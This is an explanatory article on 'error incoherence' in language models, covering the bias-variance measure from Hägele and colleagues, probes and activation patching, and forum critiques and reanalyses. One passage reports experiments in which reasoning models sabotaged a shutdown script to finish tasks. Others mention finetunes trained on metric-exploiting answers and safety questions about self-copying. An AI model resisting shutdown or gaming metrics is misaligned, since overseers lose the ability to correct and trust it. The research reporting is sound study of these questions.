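# Why language models' errors vary between runs, and whether internal uncertainty signals can explain it

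## What does it mean for a model's errors to be incoherent?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random. If the same model gets the same question thirty times, its responses will usually differ in wording and sometimes in the answer they reach. Each complete response is a *run*. Suppose two models answer a multiple-choice question with options A to D, where B is right. The first picks C in all thirty runs, while the second picks A in some runs, C in some and D in the rest. Both score zero. Asking the first model again won't produce a new answer, and nothing in its answers suggests that they are wrong. The second model's answers disagree with each other, which a user can notice without knowing that B is right.

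In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this contrast by splitting a model's error into *bias*, the part that remains after averaging its answers over runs, and *variance*, the part that comes from answers differing between runs. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error, and ranges from 0 (the same error every time) to 1 (all error comes from variation between runs). Their main finding was that error incoherence rises as models reason for longer. They wrote that they had not explored the mechanisms behind this, experimentally or theoretically.

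In one of their examples, they gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, a two-option question about being disconnected, and its answer switched between A and B in almost every run. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the dataset, so it is an extreme case. The model and the question stayed the same, so something between the question and the last token of the response must have caused the answers to differ. To explain this mechanistically, we would have to find that cause among the numbers the network computes while producing the response.

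### From activations to an answer

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model gives each token a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an *activation*, or hidden state. The Gaperon model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

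In each layer, an attention step brings in information only from the activations of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total at one token position the *residual stream*. After the last layer, in the unembedding step, a matrix converts the activation at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the model draws its next token from that distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The new token joins the text, and the whole computation repeats for the next one.

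The randomness comes from drawing each token, and *temperature* controls how much there is. The sampler divides every score by the temperature T before the softmax, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, and about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.6. As T approaches 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 1. Hägele and colleagues ran Qwen3, an open-weight model family, at a temperature of 0.6. They also restricted each draw to the 20 most probable tokens, and among those to the smallest group that holds 95% of the probability.

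Two runs on an identical prompt therefore have the same activations, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, until their tokens first differ. After that, each run processes its own text, and a single token can matter a lot or not at all.

At each step, a language model computes the probability of the next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of *answer C* is the sum of the probabilities of every possible response that ends in C. There are too many to add up, so researchers estimate the sum by running the model many times and counting how often it answers C. Uncertainty about the next token therefore differs from uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model could give "The" and "First" a probability of one half each as its opening word and reach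 C from both.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers have two basic ways of working with activations: they can measure them, or they can change them and see what happens.

A *probe* belongs to the measuring kind. It is a small classifier or regression that takes an activation as input and predicts some property, for instance whether the coming answer will be wrong. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes out the common linear form. Multiply the activation x by a vector of learned weights w, which gives a single number, then apply the sigmoid function σ to squeeze that number between 0 and 1:

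P(property present | x) = σ(x · w)

For a model of Gaperon's size, that means 4,096 weights, which the researcher fits on labeled examples. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes became popular through studies of linguistic structure, in which researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations.

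A good probe shows that the network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this lack of any causal guarantee as the method's main limitation. For example, a probe might predict wrong answers well on a mixed exam only because it detects which questions are about chemistry, a subject in which the model is weak. Its predictions would not explain how the wrong answers came about.

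An *intervention* changes activations or components during a run to test what they cause. In *activation patching*, the researcher copies an activation from one computation into another. Lincroft and colleagues describe it using three passes through the network. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third pass, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower pass. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in this context. If the output remains "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Other interventions add a chosen vector to the activations to push behaviour in some direction (*steering*) or remove a component's contribution (*ablation*).

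A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to a 2020 research programme that treated neural networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes patching as one way to look for circuits. The researcher repeats the procedure on many components, such as individual attention heads, and keeps those that affect the behaviour.

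In the Paris example, a single pass is enough to see whether an intervention changes the output token. Error incoherence is a property of many runs taken together, so an experimenter has to repeat an intervention over many runs to see any effect on it.

### The bias-variance split

The measure is based on an old result from statistics, that the average squared error always equals the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and two predictions of it are 12 and 14. The squared errors are 4 and 16, which average to 10. The mean prediction is 13, which is off by 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each prediction is 1 away from the mean prediction, so the variance is 1. Adding the squared bias and the variance gives 10, the same as the average squared error.

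For multiple-choice questions one needs a distance between answers, and the *Brier score* supplies it. Write the truth as a list y with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Write each run's answer f in the same form, or as a list of probabilities if the model gives those. A run's error is the squared distance between the two lists: subtract option by option, square the differences and add them up. If f̂ is the average of f over all runs, then

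average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + average of ‖f̂ − f‖²

On the left is the total error. The first term on the right is bias², the distance from the truth to the model's average answer. The other term is variance, the average distance from the individual runs to that average answer. (In principle there is a third term for noise in the answer key itself, which Hägele and colleagues assume to be zero.)

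For a set of questions, they define error incoherence as the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors:

error incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Because the sums come before the division, questions with larger errors get more weight, and questions that the model gets right in every run have no effect.

Hägele and colleagues calculate variance by averaging over runs of one fixed, trained model. In the classical bias-variance split from machine learning, variance is instead the disagreement among models of the same kind trained with different random seeds or different samples of data. Variance can therefore be high in the classical sense but zero in theirs. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer in every run, while a copy trained from another seed gives a different answer just as reliably.

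Runs can also differ in more than their randomly sampled tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, each prompt begins with a few example questions. Hägele and colleagues used ten random selections of these examples for every question and three runs for each selection, or thirty runs in total. Variance on these two tests therefore includes changes in the answer caused by the examples as well as by token sampling.

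### Four worked cases

The measure is easiest to understand when every run gives exactly one answer. A right run then has an error of 0, and a wrong run has an error of 2 (1 for missing the right option and 1 for choosing a wrong one). The table applies the measure to four patterns of answers. Its last column gives the *entropy* of the answers, a standard measure of spread that is 0 bits when all runs agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers.

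| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half right, half one wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half one wrong answer, half another | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Nine in ten right, the rest one wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Here is the calculation for the row with nine right answers in ten. The average answer puts 0.9 on the right option and 0.1 on the wrong one, so its squared distance from the truth is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The squared distance from the average answer is also 0.02 for a right run, and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for a wrong run. The weighted mean of these two distances is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18.

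The model that is right half the time and the model that alternates between two wrong answers have the same entropy and the same variance, because both quantities depend only on how often each answer comes up. Their error incoherence differs because it also depends on bias, which measures distance from the truth, and the model that is never right has three times as much bias. A signal inside the network that tracks how widely answers spread, such as a probe for *semantic entropy* (entropy after grouping answers with the same meaning), could therefore at best account for the variance. Explaining incoherence also requires information about whether the answers are right.

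A model can have lower entropy than another and still be more incoherent. The model that is right nine times in ten has less than half the entropy of the model that alternates between two wrong answers, but more than three times the incoherence.

High values of the measure belong to questions that the model mostly gets right, which is not what the word "incoherent" would lead most people to expect. The arithmetic is general. If p is the share of right runs and S is the sum of the squared shares of each wrong answer among the wrong runs (S = 1 if there is only one wrong answer), then the Brier version comes to

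error incoherence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + S) / 2

A model that always gets a four-option question wrong can score at most 1/3 under this formula, however evenly it spreads its answers across the wrong options. In their plain-language summary, Hägele and colleagues say that an incoherence of 1 means errors are random. This is loosely true, but when each run gives one answer, a Brier incoherence near 1 means the model is almost always right and makes only rare errors. Guessing at random among the four options gives 0.5.

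Because incoherence is calculated by summing variance and error over all questions before dividing, a few questions where the model always gives the same wrong answer can lower the figure for a whole test. Suppose a test has one such question and another that the model gets right nine times in ten. The variances add up to 0.18 and the errors to 2.2, so the test's incoherence is about 0.08. Averaging the two questions' separate values would give 0.45.

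Error incoherence reflects a model's uncertainty only when that uncertainty makes its answers differ between runs. Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models in their study for a probability for each option, partly to let them state uncertainty within a run. If a model gives each of four options 25% in every run, its bias² is 0.75, and its variance and incoherence are both 0. A model that picks one of the four at random in each run is equally uncertain and has the same bias², but its variance is 0.75.

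The paper's main text mostly uses a decomposition based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the Brier score. This divergence compares probabilities through their logarithms. The decomposition replaces the ordinary average of the runs with a geometric mean, and since the logarithm of zero is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add a tiny constant (10⁻¹²) to every probability. When each run gives a single answer, the resulting levels of error incoherence are quite different from those under the Brier score. By the same kind of arithmetic as above, the four patterns in the table come out at 0, about 0.95, about 0.47 and almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues also looked at a right-or-wrong version, which compares each run with the most common answer, but they calculated no incoherence from it because its bias and variance cannot be averaged separately over a set of questions. They report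 that all three versions behave in qualitatively similar ways. Since the level depends on the formula, it seems reasonable to take a trend in error incoherence more seriously than any particular level.

### On unit tests, incoherence is a pass rate

Coding tasks have no list of options, so Hägele and colleagues measured error with unit tests, which are automatic checks that code either passes or fails. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, and ran each model thirty times on each of 500 tasks. In each run, the model edits the code, and each test then counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. The error is the squared difference between each test's score and the target of 1, averaged over tests and runs.

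Take a single test that passes in a share p of the runs. A passing run has an error of 0 and a failing run has an error of 1, so

- the total error is 1 − p,
- bias² is (1 − p)², because the average outcome is p and the target is 1,
- variance is p(1 − p), the usual variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

When variance is divided by error, (1 − p) cancels, so the error incoherence of a single test equals its pass rate, p. A test that passes in 80% of runs has an incoherence of 0.8, and one that never passes has an incoherence of 0. Incoherence is undefined for a test that always passes, because its error is 0. This follows from the published formula and is not a finding of the paper. Incoherence also equals p for a multiple-choice question if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it is wrong, as the values of 0.5 and 0.9 in the table show.

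A task's incoherence is the average of its tests' pass rates, with each test weighted by its failure rate. If p is a test's pass rate, this is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tests divided by the sum of (1 − p). If a task has three tests with pass rates of 1, 0.8 and 0, their weights are 0, 0.2 and 1, so the test that always fails counts most and the one that always passes doesn't count at all. The task's incoherence is 0.16 / 1.2, or about 0.13.

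For a single test, incoherence equals accuracy, so a rise in incoherence can only mean that the test passes more often. Over several tests, the two can differ. If one test always passes and another always fails, the total error is 0.5 and the incoherence is 0. If both pass in half of the runs, the total error is still 0.5 but the incoherence is 0.5. So at a fixed level of error, incoherence is higher when failures are spread over all the tests than when they are concentrated on particular ones.

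However, this measure doesn't show how failures combine within a run. Two tests that each pass half the time give the same value whether they fail in the same runs or always in different ones. Failing together suggests that the model sometimes takes a wrong approach to the entire problem, while failing in different runs suggests that the repairs for the two tests may conflict. A researcher looking for a mechanism would want the individual runs as well as the summary figure.

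### The technical sense and the everyday one

Error incoherence isn't necessarily connected with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which is confused or self-contradictory. On a multiple-choice test, the calculation uses only the final answers (or the probabilities that a model assigns to them). A response could therefore contradict itself in every paragraph and add nothing to the variance, as long as all runs end on the same wrong option. Thirty clear, well-argued responses can still have a lot of variance if they split between two options.

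The mismatch is the central complaint of a critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost never wrong yet has an error incoherence close to 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every input, by contrast, counts as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model. He replied that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error, not the amount of error or the consistency of successful runs. Another reply from the paper's team suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", which is a more precise name. It also said that the study did not measure how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single response were consistent with one another.

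The other everyday reading is that an incoherent system has no stable goals. The paper can be confusing on this point because, alongside its measurements, it reports an older survey that uses "coherence" in this sense. The survey had people rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions by how well one could explain their behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. Bias and variance don't involve goals, because they are calculated from answers and an answer key.

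The critic and Sohl-Dickstein disagree mainly about whether the numbers are nevertheless evidence about a model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a system steadily pursuing an unintended goal would produce the same unwanted outcome again and again, so its errors would count as bias. If the errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal is at least unlikely to be the same from one run to the next. The critic objects that bias can also come from a lack of ability. This seems right, since a model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it in every run without pursuing any goal. Sohl-Dickstein may still be right that a steady goal would produce repeated errors, but because such errors can have other causes, a high share of bias on an exam is not evidence of a hidden goal.

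Error incoherence can also be calculated only for questions that have a right answer. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of safety questions and let the models reply freely, they no longer had a right answer from which to calculate bias. Instead, they converted each reply into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and reported how spread out the vectors were, which measures variance but not error incoherence.

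## When do models' errors vary, and does the variation come from the model?

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 in sizes up to 32 billion parameters, all reasoning models available in summer 2025. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, and the chain's length varies between questions and between runs on the same question. The models were tested on GPQA, a sample of 5,700 MMLU questions, SWE-bench and a collection of safety questions. The safety questions ask, for example, whether the model would accept changes to its training objective, and the answer key counts the reply that the model's developers would want as correct.

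Every model answered every question at least thirty times. To check that thirty was enough, Hägele and colleagues collected 100 runs per GPQA question from o3-mini and recalculated bias and variance on random subsets of those runs. The averages over the whole test settled at around thirty runs, but the values for individual questions may not settle by then, since further runs can still produce rare answers. Connecting one question's variance with the model's activations will therefore probably take more than thirty runs.

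### Longer reasoning goes with more variable errors

For the main result, they sorted each model's questions by its average reasoning length, split them into equal groups and calculated error incoherence for each. On GPQA, incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. Its level and slope were nearly the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, even though the larger ones were right more often. On SWE-bench, where length means the number of actions a model takes, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. The safety questions gave noisier results. The published graphs for the multiple-choice version leave out question sets without a noticeable trend, so I would give these results less weight than the others.

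Task difficulty could explain the finding, since models reason longer on questions that are hard for them, and accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One reader on LessWrong thought the finding was almost trivial because harder tasks produce more slips. Hägele and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps unsurprising" but consider it worth establishing, especially because they had given the commercial models a way to express uncertainty within a run.

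However, by the arithmetic of the previous section, lower accuracy by itself tends to reduce error incoherence. For incoherence to rise on hard questions, either the answers to those questions must spread out more, or the few errors on easy questions must be unusually consistent. Greater spread is at least part of the explanation, because bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, and variance increased faster. Consistent errors on easy questions may also contribute. For instance, if the answer key is wrong, a good model's correct answer is marked wrong every time, and these apparent errors would make up a larger share of the errors on easy questions, where there are few others.

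A second comparison holds the question fixed. Hägele and colleagues split each model's runs on a GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and did the same on SWE-bench with the number of actions. On both tests, the longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. This is better evidence than the comparison of sorted groups. The Qwen3 models answered with a single letter, so their total error depends only on accuracy. If two halves are about equally accurate and one is more incoherent, the answers in that half must vary more from run to run.

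This result still doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation. One critic on the forum suggested that, for many questions, a long plausible argument can support more answers than a short one can. The pattern would then be a property of the questions, and any system that reasoned through them would show it. I think this is a fair objection to treating the result as a defect of the models. But something in each run would still have to determine which of the supportable answers it reaches, so there would still be a mechanism to find. It's also possible that being undecided early on causes a model both to reason for longer and to give more varied answers.

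The median split can't separate these explanations because nobody set the length of any run. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues varied length deliberately using the reasoning budgets the companies offer (low, medium or high for the OpenAI models, and about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4). Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This change in incoherence was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs, and in the opposite direction. It counts against the view that more tokens simply mean more variation. However, the companies haven't published how the budgets work, so a larger budget may change how a model reasons as well as how long. Hägele and colleagues suspect that it allows more backtracking and error correction. They also cite a study by Ghosal and colleagues, who lengthened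 reasoning artificially by inserting the word "Wait" and attributed the resulting failures to increased output variance. Runs lengthened this way may have little in common with runs that are naturally long.

To look for error correction directly, Hägele and colleagues counted how often "Wait" appeared in the models' visible reasoning, relative to its length. If models that reconsider more often also correct more of their errors, a higher ratio should go with lower incoherence. On GPQA there was no clear relation. On MMLU a higher ratio went with higher incoherence at all model sizes, the opposite of the prediction. They suggest this might reflect overcautious self-review, but did not analyze it further. The count is a crude measure, since a model can write "Wait" and then carry on as before.

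Averaging several runs reliably reduced incoherence. The experiment used 320 runs of o4-mini on each GPQA question. The model's stated probabilities were averaged over groups of up to 32 runs, and the averages were compared with each other. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging sixteen runs left about a sixteenth of it, while bias stayed the same. Statistics predicts this for independent draws, so the result adds no new evidence about what causes the variation, but it does show which errors repeated sampling can remove. An agent working in the real world often can't average over runs, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

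### How the multiple-choice score works

Most of the multiple-choice graphs use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) version of error incoherence. Its details matter for the results on model size.

Let f[c] be the probability that a run gives to option c. The error of the run is −ln f[right], which is 0 if the run puts everything on the right option. To get the average answer f̄, take the logarithm of each option's probability, average these logarithms over the runs, convert back with the exponential function, and rescale so that the options sum to 1. Then

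bias² = −ln f̄[right]

variance = average over runs of Σ f̄[c] ln( f̄[c] / f[c] )

where the sum goes over the options. When a run answers with a single letter, the options that it didn't choose have only the 10⁻¹² that Hägele and colleagues add to every probability, so each of them contributes a logarithm of about −27.6.

Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one in 30% of its runs. The calculation goes as follows:

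- The total error is 0.7 × 27.6, or about 19.3.
- The average logarithm is −19.3 for the right option and −8.3 for the wrong one. After converting back, the wrong option outweighs the right one by about 60,000 to 1.
- The average answer is therefore almost entirely wrong, and bias² is about 11.
- The remaining 8.3 is variance, so error incoherence is 8.3 / 19.3, or about 0.43.

Now suppose the model is right in 70% of its runs. The average answer puts almost all its weight on the right option, so bias² is practically 0. The whole error of 8.3 counts as variance, and error incoherence is about 1. The two models' answers are equally spread out, and the models differ only in whether the more common answer is right.

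| Share of runs that are right | Entropy (bits) | Incoherence, Brier | Incoherence, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.70 | about 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.90 | about 1 |

When answers are single letters, the geometric mean works almost like a majority vote. If the right answer is the most common one, the KL score is close to 1, no matter how rarely the model gives a different answer.

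This problem affects some results more than others. In the main GPQA results, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini stated a probability for each option, and the logarithms are much smaller if a model avoids 0 and 1. For example, suppose every run gives 90% to one of two options and 10% to the other. KL incoherence is about 0.55 if 70% of the runs favour the right option, and about 0.25 if only 30% do. The comparisons of model size used single-letter answers, and the prompt for the multiple-choice safety questions also asked for one final answer. SWE-bench isn't affected, because its score uses squared errors on unit tests. Hägele and colleagues also ran the commercial models on GPQA with single-letter answers and report qualitatively the same behaviour.

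### Does error incoherence grow with model size?

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on the easy questions their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend they describe as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 showed no rise in incoherence on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

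The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticised how these results were presented. The abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but the critic counted more experiments in which incoherence stayed the same or fell than in which it rose. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three main settings show a clear rise. But those two are a survey of human opinions and a synthetic task with very small transformers. For language models answering questions, the relation between size and incoherence is mixed, and the authors call it "inconsistent" in their revised summary.

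The more serious challenge is that the incoherence score can be higher for a model that slightly favours the right answer than for one that answers at random. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the published code on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. An equal split among the options scored 0.940, but four right answers, three of one wrong answer and two of the other scored 0.997. Eight right answers and one wrong one scored 1.000, while one right answer and eight identical wrong ones scored 0.125.

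They then derived that, over a whole test with single-letter answers, the score is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. This ratio can rise even while a model's answers become more stable. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and is right in seven runs out of ten on each of the others. Fifteen runs differ from the most common answer and 65 are wrong, so the score is about 0.23. A larger model gets four of the first five questions right every time, gives the same wrong answer to the fifth every time, and is right in eight runs out of ten on each of the others. Now only ten runs differ from the most common answer, but the number of wrong runs has fallen further, to 20, so the score rises to 0.5.

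Graham and colleagues checked whether this happens in the actual data. They took the raw answers of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to the hardest fifth of MMLU and calculated four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers,
- how often two runs on the same question disagree,
- how often a run departs from the most common answer,
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

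All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. The same was true on GPQA, for both the full test and its hardest fifth. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest model had higher error incoherence than the smallest on the same MMLU questions.

These results don't contradict the original ones. Hägele and colleagues set out to measure the composition of the error, and they state that total error falls with model size. Variance can shrink while its share of the error grows, if bias shrinks faster. But in the reanalysis, variability doesn't seem to increase with model size, so there is no increase for an internal mechanism to explain. A mechanism would instead have to explain why large models lose their repeated wrong answers faster than their occasional ones. Part of this difference comes from the effect of improving accuracy on variance's share of the error.

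The reanalysis compares model sizes, not reasoning lengths. I don't think the same argument accounts for the length result. Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so its built-in effect would lower the score. Across the median split, accuracy is about equal, so that effect would leave the score unchanged. The trend with reasoning length therefore looks like a better target for a mechanistic explanation than the trend with model size.

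### The authors' conjecture

Hägele and colleagues offer a conjecture, though they tested no mechanism for either trend. They describe a language model as a *dynamical system*, one whose state changes step by step according to a fixed rule. As the model generates text, it traces a path through a space with very many dimensions. An optimizer is a dynamical system whose path keeps moving towards one goal, which most paths don't do. They argue that keeping a system on a path towards one goal takes many constraints, often a number that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that this may be harder for larger models because they have more possible states and actions.

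Part of the argument is that optimizers of a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that a system chosen at random would practically never be one. The LessWrong critic objected that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet language models produce it. Training doesn't choose systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said his point was that almost any interesting property takes work to instil. This version of the argument seems right but weak. It gives a reason not to take consistency for granted, but no reason to expect consistency to be harder to train than any other property.

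The other half of the conjecture is that variance normally accumulates along a path unless something corrects it. If each of n steps adds an independent error with variance v, the total variance is nv, so a run twice as long has twice the variance. Such accumulation would produce the observed trend with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues saw a similar rise over steps in a small synthetic experiment, where they trained transformers to imitate an optimizer. Accumulation would also fit the suggestion that larger budgets help by improving error correction. But the language-model experiments don't show that errors build up gradually. One early choice could equally well determine all the later steps.

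Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies, contribute to the same incoherence figure. This is plausible because the figure depends only on the final answers.

The other main disagreement on the forum was about what the results imply for future AI. After the criticism of the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues revised their plain-language summary to say "error incoherence", but they kept the suggestion that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The critic thought the experiments couldn't support this, whatever their results. Sohl-Dickstein answered that measured trends have often extrapolated well from small models to large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. The reanalysis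 weakens that reply for model size, since the trend he would extrapolate depends heavily on the choice of measure.

### Ambiguous questions and indifferent answers

A model's answers can differ between runs even when nothing has gone wrong inside it. Graham and colleagues give two reasons for this besides harmless changes of wording. The question may be *ambiguous*, so that the model interprets it in different reasonable ways on different runs, or the model may be *indifferent*, with no real preference among the available answers.

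Their example of ambiguity is a set of experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave reasoning models a series of problems and an instruction to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, which looks like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. Their example of indifference is a study in which models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. A model forced to name a country will name one, perhaps because of some weak association. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

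Both reasons are relevant to the safety questions of Hägele and colleagues, including the one about being disconnected, where Sonnet 4 had to choose A or B and kept switching between them. If the model had no settled preference, small chance differences between runs would determine its answer, and the measured variance would be high. Exam questions have one right answer, so this kind of indifference rarely arises, but a model that must give a letter without knowing the answer is in a similar position.

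To exclude these causes as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that have a single natural reading and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. In one, someone who has had four beers in two hours asks whether it is fine to drive home. Others ask the model which tools it has, or what it would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered each question twenty times in its own words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all twenty responses together and sorted them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. A model that declined in every run, or said in every run that it had no preference, counted as taking a single position.

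The score is the entropy of these groups in *nats*, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If one response out of twenty disagrees with the rest, the score is about 0.20 nats. An even split between two positions gives 0.69.

Sixteen commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 0.06 nats on average. A model would get that score if one of its twenty responses differed from the rest on three questions in ten, and all twenty agreed on the others. Each model took a single position across all twenty runs on 71% to 94% of the questions. The models included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which rarely contradict themselves on these questions even though their errors vary so much on hard exam questions.

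The study also included *narrow finetunes* of GPT-4.1, which are versions trained further on one specialised kind of data. Researchers had made most of the datasets to study how bad behaviour spreads. One consists of insecure code, another of answers that exploit a stated metric instead of doing the task, and a third of harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. The finetunes scored between 0.10 and 0.85 nats higher than the commercial models. The insecure-code model reached 0.89 nats, which is more spread than an even split between two positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it who it was, its twenty answers described five incompatible identities.

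GPT-4.1 and its finetunes answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain this difference. Training must have changed something in the model. The two most incoherent finetunes, however, had also become less capable, dropping from 94% to 78% and 74% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Others lost nothing on that test but were still more incoherent than the commercial models. Adding written-out reasoning to the training data lowered the incoherence of three finetunes by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but not to normal levels. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did return two politically slanted finetunes to the usual level, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

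A smaller experiment used three framings of each of 20 questions, for example a neutral one, one that offered a tip and one that made a threat. Where there was much spread, the part of the total entropy that remained among runs with identical framing was several times larger than the part associated with the framing. The finetunes' contradictions therefore mostly don't depend on changes to the prompt.

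The low scores of the commercial models are harder to interpret. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and they admit that what they count as a clear-cut answer overlaps with what companies train their models to say. They also turned reasoning off or set it to low effort, so their results don't show whether long reasoning makes these models contradict themselves, even on clear questions. The results do suggest that researchers should check whether variation on contested or forced-choice questions comes from ambiguity or indifference before looking for its cause in the activations.

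In one check on the judge, they turned the responses into vectors with a text-embedding model and grouped them by similarity. This produced 6.3 groups per question on average, while the judge found only 1.5 incompatible positions. For safety questions without answer options, Hägele and colleagues had measured variance by the spread of such vectors, and found that it mostly increased with reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues used a larger embedding model and didn't form groups, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a good part of the spread they measured probably came from differences in wording or detail rather than changes of position.

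### Separating noise from persistent inconsistency

Models can also be inconsistent in a way that doesn't vary between runs. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether the probabilities that models give fit together. The test uses the law of total probability. If z stands for the possible states of something unknown, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one item, several news sources have reported on whether a factory will close, and the model is given each source's past accuracy. The correct probability that the factory closes is 0.307. This can also be calculated from the probabilities that a certain newspaper is careful (0.258) or careless (0.742), and the probability of closure in each case (0.114 and 0.374), since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.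 The *residual* is the difference between the model's direct answer and the probability calculated from its other answers, measured in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

A single large residual could be an accident of one response. For 60 of the items, Potash therefore put every question in three wordings and treated the residual for item i in wording k as

r = μ + e

with μ fixed for the item and e changing from wording to wording. If the three residuals are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, they average to 0 and look like noise. If they are all close to 0.3, the model's judgments conflict however one asks. To estimate the typical size of μ, Potash squared each item's average residual, took the mean over items, subtracted a third of the noise variance (the part that is left after averaging three wordings) and took the square root.

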